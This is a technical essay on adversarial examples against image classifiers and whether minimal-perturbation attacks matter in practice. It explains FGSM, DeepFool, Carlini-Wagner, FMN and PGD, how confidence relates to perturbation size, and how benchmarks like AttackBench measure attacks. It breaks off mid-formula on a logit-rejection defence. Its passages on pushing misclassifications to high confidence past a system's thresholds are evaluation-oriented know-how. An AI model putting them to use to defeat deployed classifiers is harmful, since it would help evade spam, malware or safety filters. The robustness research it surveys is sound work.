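# How confident classifiers are in adversarial errors, and how serious minimal-perturbation attacks are in practice

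## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "school bus". An adversarial example is an input that somebody has slightly altered to make the classifier return a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a network give a picture any label they chose. This worked for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, a network labelled a random selection of pictures correctly, then labelled all of them "ostrich" after the researchers altered them.

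Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations do. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although those looked almost unchanged. Images are the most studied case, but spam filters and malware detectors are classifiers too, and researchers were already evading spam filters in 2004.

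Many methods for finding adversarial examples search for the smallest change that alters the label. These minimal-perturbation attacks tend to stop as soon as the label flips, where the classifier is unsure. Some people conclude that such attacks therefore matter little in practice. Evaluating that conclusion requires a few definitions.

### From scores to confidence

A neural network does not produce a label directly. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, its probability is

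$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax converts a network's logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability. If a network gives "cat" a logit of 4, "dog" 2 and "fox" 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The label is "cat", and the confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, is about 84%. The logit gap, which is the highest logit minus the next highest, is 2. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A gap of 2 always makes the top class $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the runner-up.

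Now suppose the logits are 3, 3 and 1. "Cat" and "dog" tie at 47% each, so the input sits on the decision boundary between them. Confidence at a tie cannot exceed 50%, because two equal probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. With a thousand classes it can be far lower, because the other classes can take up much of the probability.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) write in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that users of these networks treat the softmax output as a probability. However, the softmax formula does not ensure that predictions made with 84% confidence are correct 84% of the time. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and a network may lack it.

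### Measuring a change, and what the attacker knows

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how we measure size. Carlini and Wagner describe the three commonly used measures, which are all norms (functions that map a list of changes to a single number). L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

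The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same changes differently. In a greyscale picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an L0 of 10,000, an L∞ of 0.01 and an L2 of 1. Turning one black pixel white gives an L0 of 1, an L∞ of 1 and an L2 of 1. The first change is a faint haze and the second a visible dot, although they have the same L2 size. Carlini and Wagner grant that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. A reported size therefore cannot be interpreted without its norm, and sizes in different norms cannot be compared.

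With a norm in hand, the search that Szegedy and colleagues set up is easy to state. For a picture $x$, a classifier $f$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, find the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

where the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the legal range. This is a targeted attack, because it demands a particular wrong label; an untargeted attack accepts any. The problem has no exact formula for its solution, so attacks approximate it step by step. The consequence, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) states plainly, is that every attack returns an upper bound. The true smallest change may be smaller than the one the attack found.

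The alternative is to fix a budget ε for the size of the change and do as much damage as possible within it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) derives both families of attack from one problem with two conflicting goals, a small change and a confident error.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2019) write in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that a white-box attacker has "full control over the network", while a black-box attacker may only query it. A white-box attacker can therefore compute how each pixel raises or lowers each logit, whereas a black-box attacker sees only the labels, or perhaps confidences, returned for the inputs they send. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, calls the white-box assumption very strong, justifies it as a test against the worst case, and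 regards black-box attacks as the most practical. Researchers nonetheless test defences mostly with white-box attacks, according to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), so the attacker in a laboratory test usually knows more than the attackers most systems will face.

### The panda

A tiny change to an image can make a classifier more confident in a wrong label than it was in the right one. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which an image network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When the researchers added a faint pattern to the photograph, the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The pattern changed no value in the picture by more than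 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

The pattern came from the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the training cost, which rises as the network does worse on the true label $y$, and $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the cost, then changes the value by the full ε in that direction.

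Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how many invisible changes to a classifier's inputs can add up to a large change in its score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the score rises by 7. If that score is the logit for one class and the other logits stay the same, the class becomes about 1,100 times more probable relative to each of the others.

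The high confidence of the panda error depends partly on the attack, which changed the image by the full amount it was allowed. Carlini and Wagner stress that the attack's inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest change. If the original photograph is gradually faded into the altered one, the network's scores change continuously, so at some point "panda" must tie with another class, and there the confidence is at most 50%. With the same network and photograph, a search for the smallest change in that direction would have stopped just beyond the tie and reported a smaller change and a much less confident error.

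Error rates and confidence depend on the model as well as the attack. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 (a quarter of the range from black to white), Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple softmax classifier err on 99.9% of the test set, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network erred less often, on 89.4%, but its average confidence was 97.6%. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near points it has stored, erred on 55.4%, with low confidence in its errors. The budget is large, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the digits are essentially pure black and white and that people can still read them after the attack.

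### The argument for discounting these attacks

Someone can accept everything so far and still hold that minimal-perturbation attacks are mostly a laboratory concern. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. *Confidence:* minimal-perturbation attacks yield errors of low confidence.
2. *Handling:* deployed systems deal safely with low-confidence outputs.
3. *Attackers:* real attackers keep to the smallest change that works.

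If all three premises hold, an attacker can cause only low-confidence errors, the system catches low-confidence outputs, and little harm follows. If any premise fails, that conclusion no longer follows. Without the premise about attackers, for example, an attacker could keep altering an input after it crossed the decision boundary, until the classifier gave the wrong answer with high confidence.

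Geometry supports the confidence premise, because the exact smallest change that alters the classification ends at the decision boundary, where two classes tie. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) includes a conceptual drawing of the same contrast, in which attacks that maximise confidence need larger changes and produce more confident errors. But the drawing is only conceptual, and real attacks only approximate the smallest change. The premise would be false if they commonly stopped well past the boundary, or if a negligible step past it raised confidence from 50% to 95%. It also depends on what "low" means. The classifier gave the unmodified panda image only 57.7% confidence, so an error at 55% would have been only slightly less confident.

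What happens to a doubtful output depends on the system around the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) describe a bank that can safely use a credit-approval algorithm vulnerable to adversarial examples if an employee double-checks its decisions. They also write that in most cases nobody supervises the machine. The handling premise would be false for any system that acts on the top label whatever its confidence, or whose fallback is what the attacker wanted. For example, if a spam filter sends doubtful messages to the inbox, the spammer succeeds. Serban and colleagues list "confidence reduction" as an attacker's goal in its own right, and note that the literature on adversarial examples has not explored it. A system that rejected everything below 60% confidence would also have rejected the unaltered panda image.

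Of the premises, security researchers most directly dispute the one about attackers. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. That requirement came from Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying the stability of neural networks and had no attacker in mind. *Wild Patterns* finds it more reasonable to assume that an attacker will make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, within the limits of what he can change. Serban and colleagues ask why anyone would insist on tiny changes if a machine cannot tell large ones from small, though they acknowledge one reason, which is that a less noticeable attack may work for longer before anyone detects it.

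These arguments are about what an attacker would sensibly do, not what attackers have done. The premise would be false if attackers in the setting at hand could make changes larger than the bare minimum, even if the size of those changes were still limited. The panda attack changed each pixel by no more than 0.007 and still reached 99.3% confidence, so an attacker may have to keep a change small without having to make it as small as possible.

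If this premise fails, the low confidence seen in a minimal-perturbation test is an artifact of the test, and an attacker who perturbed the input further would get a more confident error. The measured distance would still be an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

### What "severe" can mean

People who disagree about how severe an attack is are often measuring different things. Research papers mostly report how often the attack succeeds. Cinà and colleagues give the usual formula, the attack success rate, which for a set $D$ of inputs $x$ with true labels $y$ and altered versions $x_{adv}$ amounts to

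$$\text{ASR}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{I}\left(f(x_{adv}) \neq y \ \text{ and } \ \|x_{adv} - x\|_p \le \epsilon\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after a change within the budget. This share depends heavily on ε, as Cinà and colleagues warn. Without a limit on the size of the change, the share is nearly uninformative, because enough change will turn any picture into any other. A 100% success rate for a minimal-perturbation attack therefore means very little unless the distances are reported too.

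Severity can also mean how much harm an error does. Carlini and Wagner point out that a malware detector has failed entirely if slight edits to a malicious file make it pass as harmless. In the bank with the diligent employee, attacks with the same success rate might take up only a few minutes of staff time.

Another factor is how likely anyone is to attempt the attack, since even an attack that always succeeds and does terrible harm may be one that nobody would choose. Researchers have shown that small alterations to a stop sign can mislead a self-driving car's vision system, but Serban and colleagues observe that covering or removing the sign is easier.

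Expected harm is roughly the product of how often people attempt an attack, how often it succeeds, and how much harm each success does, so it is small if any of the three is near zero. The three are not independent, because people are more likely to attempt an attack that works and benefits them. Those who discount minimal-perturbation attacks can accept that the attacks always flip the label, because they argue that this kind of flip does little harm and that attackers cannot cause a more harmful one.

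*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) defines "adversarial severity" as the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, counting only inputs that have one within ε. A smaller value is worse. Because the measure includes only distance and not harm, a network can score very badly on it even in a system where its errors hurt nobody.

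## Choosing the attack and knowing what it does to confidence

How confident an adversarial error turns out to be depends largely on which problem the attack solves. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, a minimal-perturbation attack looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c z_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. This is the untargeted form of the search that Szegedy and colleagues set up, and the wrong class only has to come first, by however small a margin. A fixed-budget attack solves a different problem:

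$$\max_\delta L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The loss $L$ measures the classifier's error on the true label, as the training cost $J$ did in the panda attack. A larger change is not penalized if it stays within the budget, so nothing makes the attack stop at the first misclassification.

### How the main attacks work

**DeepFool** is a minimal-perturbation attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a case with an exact answer. Suppose there are two classes and a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the flat surface where $f$ is zero, and the shortest route to it runs along $w$:

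$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

The length of this change is $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. If the score is 6 and $w$ has length 3, the boundary is 2 units away.

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance it is roughly so. DeepFool therefore treats it as linear, takes a step, and looks again:

1. For each wrong class, compute how far its logit trails that of the original class, and how fast a change to the input could close the gap.
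2. Divide the first number by the second, which gives an estimated distance to each class.
3. Step to the nearest one.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. If one class's score is 4 below the top score and the gap closes by 2 per unit of distance, its boundary is 2 units away. If another class's score is 6 below but the gap closes by 6 per unit, its boundary is only 1 unit away, so DeepFool moves the input toward that boundary.

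DeepFool's steps often land on the boundary, where the label has not quite flipped, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02. That 2% is the only margin the method adds on purpose. On GoogLeNet, the network that mislabelled the panda, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% with a budget set to fool 90% of the images. DeepFool is greedy, however, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not claim that it always finds the smallest change that would flip the label.

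**The Carlini-Wagner attack** usually gets closer. It folds the distance and the error into one quantity and minimises their sum:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The term $f$ measures how far $t$'s score is below the highest score among the other classes, and it becomes negative once $t$ scores highest. If κ is zero, though, $f$ stops falling when the two scores are equal, and after that only the distance matters.

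The weight $c$ sets how much the error counts against the distance. If it is too small, the search never crosses the boundary, but if it is too large, the search follows whichever direction reduces $f$ fastest and ends up further from the original image than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the search for a series of values of $c$ and look for the smallest one that works. When they compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values per image, with 10,000 steps for each. A change of variables keeps every pixel in its legal range. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, their untargeted attack had an average L2 distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

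**Fast Minimum-Norm** (FMN) avoids the search over $c$ by keeping a provisional budget for each input. Each step follows the gradient towards a wrong label and then pulls the result back inside that budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* explains that the budget shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful change so far when a step succeeds, and grows when a step fails. These adjustments get smaller over the run, so the search moves back and forth across the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts. FMN returns the smallest change that worked, which normally puts the input just on the wrong side of the boundary.

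**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) is the usual fixed-budget attack. In its L∞ form it repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size α:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_i + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_i, y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the legal range, back to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit on the fourth step. Plain PGD runs for a set number of steps, even if the label flips earlier.

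PGD does not quite maximise confidence, though. The usual training cost $J$ is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, so the attack lowers that probability regardless of how the rest is divided among the wrong classes. The untargeted maximum-confidence attack in *Wild Patterns* has a milder form of the same problem, because it maximises the lead of the strongest wrong class over the *true* class. If two wrong classes both have a logit of 10 and the true class has 0, that lead is 10 but the confidence is only about 50%. The targeted version maximises the lead of one chosen class over all the others, which is the logit gap. Running it against several wrong classes and keeping the most confident result is therefore a better way to measure how confident an error can get.

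### Why the smallest change ends in doubt

The smallest adversarial change must put the input exactly on the decision boundary, where the original class and a wrong class tie. If the wrong class were strictly ahead, a slightly smaller change in the same direction would still leave it ahead, because a network's logits vary continuously with its input.

As the previous section showed, a tie caps the confidence at 50%. There is also a floor. With $K$ classes, let $p$ be the probability of each of the two tied classes. No class has more than $p$, and together they add up to 1, so $Kp \ge 1$. Hence

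$$\frac{1}{K} \le p \le \frac{1}{2}$$

With ten classes the confidence at the boundary lies between 10% and 50%. With a thousand it lies between 0.1% and 50%.

The argument applies only to norms that fall when the whole change is scaled down, such as L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L∞. It does not apply to L0, which counts altered pixels, because a pixel altered by half as much still counts as one. An attack that minimises L0 can therefore finish well past the boundary without increasing the norm.

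The argument also depends on inputs being able to vary by arbitrarily small amounts, which real images can't do. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner report an average untargeted L∞ distance of 0.004, which is about one step. If the boundary is half a step away, the nearest image that can be stored on the other side may already be some way past it. The steps are coarser in spam filtering, where the smallest edit is a word. Removing one heavily weighted word can move a message far past the boundary, even when no smaller edit would have crossed it.

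### κ: asking for a margin

The Carlini-Wagner attack has a parameter, κ, that controls its stopping point. When κ is above zero, the term $f$ keeps falling until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero in their main comparisons, so the distances they report are for errors with almost no margin.

A given κ does not correspond to a single confidence. The least favourable case is the one in which all the other classes trail by exactly κ, and then

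$$p_{\min} = \frac{e^\kappa}{e^\kappa + K - 1}$$

| Number of classes | κ = 0 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 10 | 10% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13% | 96% |

With a thousand classes, κ = 5 guarantees a confidence of only about 13%. The actual confidence is often much higher, because most of the other classes usually trail by far more than κ. But if a report gives only "κ = 5", readers can't tell whether the classifier made its errors with low confidence or near certainty.

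### The price of confidence

How much further must an attacker go to turn a hesitant error into a confident one? A linear model with two classes gives an exact answer. Let $g$ be the logit gap on the unaltered input, where the right class leads. Along the shortest route the lead falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at the smallest change that works. If the attacker keeps going to $s$ times that distance, the wrong class leads by $g(s-1)$ and its confidence is

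$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(s-1)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 1 + \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the clean gap is 10, the logarithm is 2.20 for 90% confidence and 4.60 for 99%, so the attacker needs 1.22 times the smallest change to reach 90% and 1.46 times to reach 99%. At twice the smallest change, the wrong class is as probable as the right class was originally.

| Clean logit gap | Original confidence | Change needed for 90% in the wrong class | Change needed for 99% |
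|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.55 times the smallest | 2.15 times |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.22 times | 1.46 times |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |

In the table, the more confident the classifier was in the right answer, the smaller the proportional increase in perturbation needed to make it confident in the wrong one. The extra distance needed to get from 50% to 99% confidence depends only on how steeply the logits change, so it is the same for two inputs with the same slope. The input with the larger clean gap starts further from the boundary, so the extra distance is a smaller share of its total.

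Most of the change in probability also happens near the boundary. With a clean gap of 10, the wrong class has a probability of 0.7% halfway to the boundary, 27% nine tenths of the way there, and 73% one tenth of that distance past it. DeepFool's 2% overshoot would give about 55%.

### What real networks do

Carlini and Wagner found some evidence that the linear picture is reasonable up to the boundary. They drew a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, on handwritten digits and again on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Along these lines, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns this rise into an S-shaped curve, so a loss computed from the softmax output was about half a million times steeper at the adversarial example than at the original image.

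These lines stop at the adversarial example, so they show little about what happens beyond the boundary, where the slope may change. Some pixels will reach black or white and can't be pushed further, and other classes may rise along with the wrong one and take some of the probability. These effects make a given confidence require a larger perturbation than in the linear model. But an attacker who wants confidence doesn't have to follow the shortest route to the boundary, and another direction may reach 99% with a smaller perturbation.

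The scale of the logits matters even more. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, called the temperature, and drops the division when the network goes into use. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation at a temperature of 100 raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. Yet when they varied the temperature from 1 to 100, it had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example that their L2 attack could find.

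When those two findings are applied to the linear model, multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the boundary where it was but raises the clean gap from 10 to 1,000. Reaching 99% confidence then takes a perturbation less than half a percent larger than the smallest one that changes the label, and a 2% overshoot produces an error whose confidence rounds to 1 at eight decimal places. So the claim that minimal-perturbation attacks give low-confidence errors holds at the boundary itself but can fail just beyond it. The width of the low-confidence region depends on the network.

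Defences can also widen that zone. *Wild Patterns* notes that training a model to withstand worst-case changes mainly smooths its decision function, which makes the output less sensitive to the input. In the linear model, a gentler slope increases the extra distance needed to reach any given confidence. A later section covers measurements across many models, which can show how far this holds.

Direct measurements of distortion against confidence are rarer. In *DNNShield*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) attacked one image at several levels of confidence. The first version had low distortion and a confidence of 4.18, and the second had a confidence of 12 and more distortion, which they judged still invisible to the naked eye. Going beyond 12 increased the distortion significantly. The pattern fits the idea that some extra confidence requires little extra distortion, but the distortion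 rises steeply at higher confidence, which the linear model does not predict.

The example is one image. Samavatian and colleagues measure the classifier's confidence with a Z-score instead of a softmax probability. The Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the highest logit exceeds the average logit. Doubling all the logits would raise the top class's softmax probability but leave its Z-score unchanged. Two classes tied for the highest logit would both have a high Z-score, although neither could have a softmax probability above 50%. The figures 4.18 and 12 therefore cannot be converted into probabilities without the full set of logits.

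Other tests vary κ to see what the added confidence achieves. Carlini and Wagner raised it from 0 to 40 and found that more of their examples fooled a second network as it rose. Samavatian and colleagues varied κ in attacks on two image networks whose defences add small errors to the network's own calculations. Such errors tend to push a low-confidence adversarial example back across the boundary. Most of these defences restored the right label fairly often at low and medium confidence, but in fewer than 20% of cases at high confidence. Detecting an attack was easier than correcting it, but above a Z-score of 8 the detection rate of most defences also fell below half. These results show that higher confidence helps an attacker, but they don't measure how much distortion each increase in κ adds. A tester who needs to know that has to record the size of the change at every κ.

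### Sensitivity and security

In *Wild Patterns*, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli argue that minimal-perturbation attacks measure a classifier's sensitivity, meaning how small a change can alter its output. They consider maximum-confidence attacks a better test of its security, meaning how well it withstands an attacker who uses all the freedom available.

Their case rests partly on the assumption about attackers described in the previous section, and partly on the fact that several defences proposed against minimally perturbed examples were later broken by high-confidence ones. They also note that a tester who runs a maximum-confidence attack at a series of budgets can draw a security evaluation curve, which gives the classifier's accuracy at each budget. The curve supports statements such as "with noise of at most ε, accuracy drops by no more than so much". They argue that minimal perturbations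 support such statements only for an average level of noise.

The statistical point is the weakest of these, because it is fair only against papers that report just an average distance. A minimal-perturbation attack produces a distance for every input, and the fraction of inputs whose distance exceeds ε is the accuracy at ε, so the same distances give the accuracy at every ε. *Adversarial Frontiers*, which Biggio and Roli co-wrote nine years later, draws its curves this way. Neither kind of attack provides a guarantee, since a stronger attack might lower the curve.

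The point about confidence still holds. A curve of this kind counts a wrong label at 51% confidence the same as one at 99.9%. For example, two classifiers that are linear in the sense above can have the same smallest change for an input, 1 unit, but clean gaps of 4 and 20. Their error curves for that input are identical, yet an attacker with a budget of 1.3 units can push the first to 77% confidence in the wrong class and the second to 99.8%. If a system refuses to act below 90% confidence, this attack succeeds only against the second classifier, which is therefore less secure even though the two are equally sensitive.

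Minimal-perturbation attacks are still the right tool for checking whether any error exists within a budget, which is what most robustness benchmarks count. They also save work when comparing two models. Every distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest distance that causes an error, so further searching can only make a model look weaker. In an example from *Adversarial Frontiers*, a brief search of one model put its whole curve below the curve from a search of another model that ran three times as long, so the tester could reject the first model without searching further.

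If the clean logit gap is known, the distance also gives a rough forecast of confidence. Suppose the gap is 10, the smallest change found is 0.3 in L2, and the attacker may use 0.5. The ratio is 1.67, so the linear model predicts a lead of about 6.7 for the wrong class and a confidence of 99.9%. Real networks will depart from that figure, for the reasons given above, but the forecast is enough to show that an error with 50% confidence in the test is not reassuring here. A maximum-confidence attack at 0.5 would show how confident the errors actually get.

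### Current practice

The name of an attack is a poor guide to how well it ran. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The paper scored attacks on "optimality", which is 100% if, on every image, the attack matches the smallest distance that any attack in the comparison found.

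The best L2 score on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, shared by the Decoupled Direction and Norm attack and by Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. FMN reached 90.8%. DeepFool came near the bottom, with 40.6% in one library and 32.3% in another, but it is much faster because it stops when it first crosses the decision boundary. In the first library it used about 510 queries, a quarter of the number allowed.

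A low optimality score gives no direct information about confidence. DeepFool may stop at a part of the boundary that is further away than necessary, but the classifier is just as uncertain there as at the nearest point. A large reported distance is therefore not evidence that the error was confident.

Auto-PGD's high score also needs careful interpretation, because it is a fixed-budget attack. Cinà and colleagues measured it on distance by searching for the smallest budget at which it still succeeded. Run that way, it too should end close to the boundary. They also note that many implementations return the last example of a run, which may not be the best one found. Their benchmark instead keeps the successful example with the smallest perturbation. Interpreting a confidence figure therefore requires knowing which example the software kept.

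Implementation details affected the scores as much as the choice of attack did. Auto-PGD in L1 scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART's default setting restarts the search five times, which uses up the queries before the attack can try smaller perturbation budgets. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors in several libraries. A weak result from a minimal-perturbation attack may therefore reflect a default setting.

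No single attack is best on every image, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) combines several into ensembles. For each image, the method keeps the smallest change that any of the attacks finds. It divides a fixed number of queries among the attacks according to how much each adds. The researchers built ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others.

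The comparison was with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of defended models. Over the whole curve, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models in L1, on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L∞. At AutoAttack's reference budget, the ensemble did at least as well on all 13 models in L2 but on only 5 in L∞. AutoAttack was ahead in L∞ by an average of 0.2 percentage points, so it is still competitive when testing at a single L∞ budget.

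When the L2 budget ε varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. A claim that one model is more robust than another may therefore hold at one budget but not another, which is a good reason to measure distances and plot the whole curve across budgets.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which keeps trying to increase the loss within the perturbation budget. A third, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. A single run can therefore produce errors from both kinds of search, and their average confidence has no clear meaning unless the two kinds are separated first.

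The new ensembles contain only white-box gradient attacks, so they do not fairly test a defence that hides its gradients. They also optimise only distance. A tester who cares about confidence can use them to find which inputs can be made adversarial within the perturbation budget. The tester should then attack those inputs again at the full budget with a targeted maximum-confidence attack, and record the logits from both attacks.

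## Measuring the confidence of a wrong prediction

After an attack produces a misclassified input, a tester can read the classifier's logit for every class. Most reports reduce these logits to one number, the confidence. Alternatives are the logit gap, the highest logit and the entropy of the output, but these measures can indicate different levels of certainty for the same prediction.

### Four summaries of one output

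Entropy measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For ten classes, the maximum is 2.30. The invented outputs below show how the four measures differ.

| Logits of the ten classes | Confidence | Logit gap | Highest logit | Entropy |
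|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6, and nine at 0 | 60% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.55 |
| 60, 59.6, and eight at 0 | 60% | 0.4 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 20, and nine at 0 | 100% (rounded) | 20 | 20 | 0.00 |
| 400, 380, and eight at 0 | 100% (rounded) | 20 | 400 | 0.00 |

Confidence is the number to record if the system compares it with a threshold. But it is 60% in both of the first two rows, even though the remaining 40% is spread thinly over nine classes in the first and is almost all on one class in the second. Entropy distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't show which classes share the probability. Like confidence, it also levels off once one class has nearly all the probability.

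The logit gap is zero at the decision boundary, so it is the most direct check on whether an attack stopped there. It also keeps growing after the confidence has rounded to 100%. But it ignores every class below the top two. In the first row, a gap of 2.6 corresponds to 60% confidence, but with only two classes it would correspond to 93%.

The highest logit is hard to interpret alone, because adding 10 to every logit raises it by 10 and changes no probability. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises it for disregarding the other classes. But the highest logit can carry information that the softmax discards. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) reports that it was better than the top softmax probability at picking out images unlike the training data, in tests on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes)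 and Places365 (photographs of scenes). This result may not hold for adversarial images, because an attacker can choose which logits to raise.

None of the four measures shows which class ranked second, so a tester should also record the true class's logit. After a successful minimal-perturbation attack, the true class is normally a close second. If it ranks much lower, low confidence means something different, as the following experiments show.

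### What the softmax conceals

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, made three adversarial versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. The image network ResNet-50 had labelled the original correctly with 99% confidence. It labelled all three adversarial versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, but the "radio" logit was about 100 in the first, 500 in the second and 4,000 in the third. No image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52 for any class, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

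The confidences are identical because computers store probabilities with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class probability rounds to 1 once the top logit exceeds the other by about 17. With a thousand classes, a gap of about 24 is enough even if all the others are tied for second place. Raising the top logit further leaves the recorded confidence at 1, so a "100% confident" error may have a gap just past this point or one that the attack has made far larger than any real photograph produces.

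In their second experiment, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together. Once both logits were far above the other 998, the confidence depended almost entirely on the difference between those two. The researchers pushed the lower logit harder at each step, which kept the higher one from getting far ahead. For examples made on one network, VGG-16, and tested on another, ResNet-50, the average confidence on VGG-16 stayed at about 0.6 while the share that also fooled ResNet-50 kept rising. Someone judging these examples by confidence alone would mistake them for weak ones.

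The experiments have two limitations. First, the attack required pixel values to stay legal but did not limit the size of the change. Ozbulak and colleagues state that penalising distance would not alter the results for logits and confidence, but they report no test of this. Second, they started with 2,500 images per network and removed the 200 to 500 examples that had not fooled the second network after 500 steps. The transfer rate is therefore 100% by construction and does not measure how often such an attack succeeds. The experiments do establish that an error can have 60% confidence without being close to the original class.

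After a minimal-perturbation attack, 60% confidence in the wrong class usually means that the true class is a close second, and a slight further change to the image might restore it. After the two-class attack, the same change would probably replace one wrong label with the other. The true class's logit distinguishes the two cases.

### Rejecting abnormal logits

If real photographs never produce a logit of 4,000, a system could refuse any input that does. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, turned this into a rule with a separate limit for each class:

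$$T_c = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

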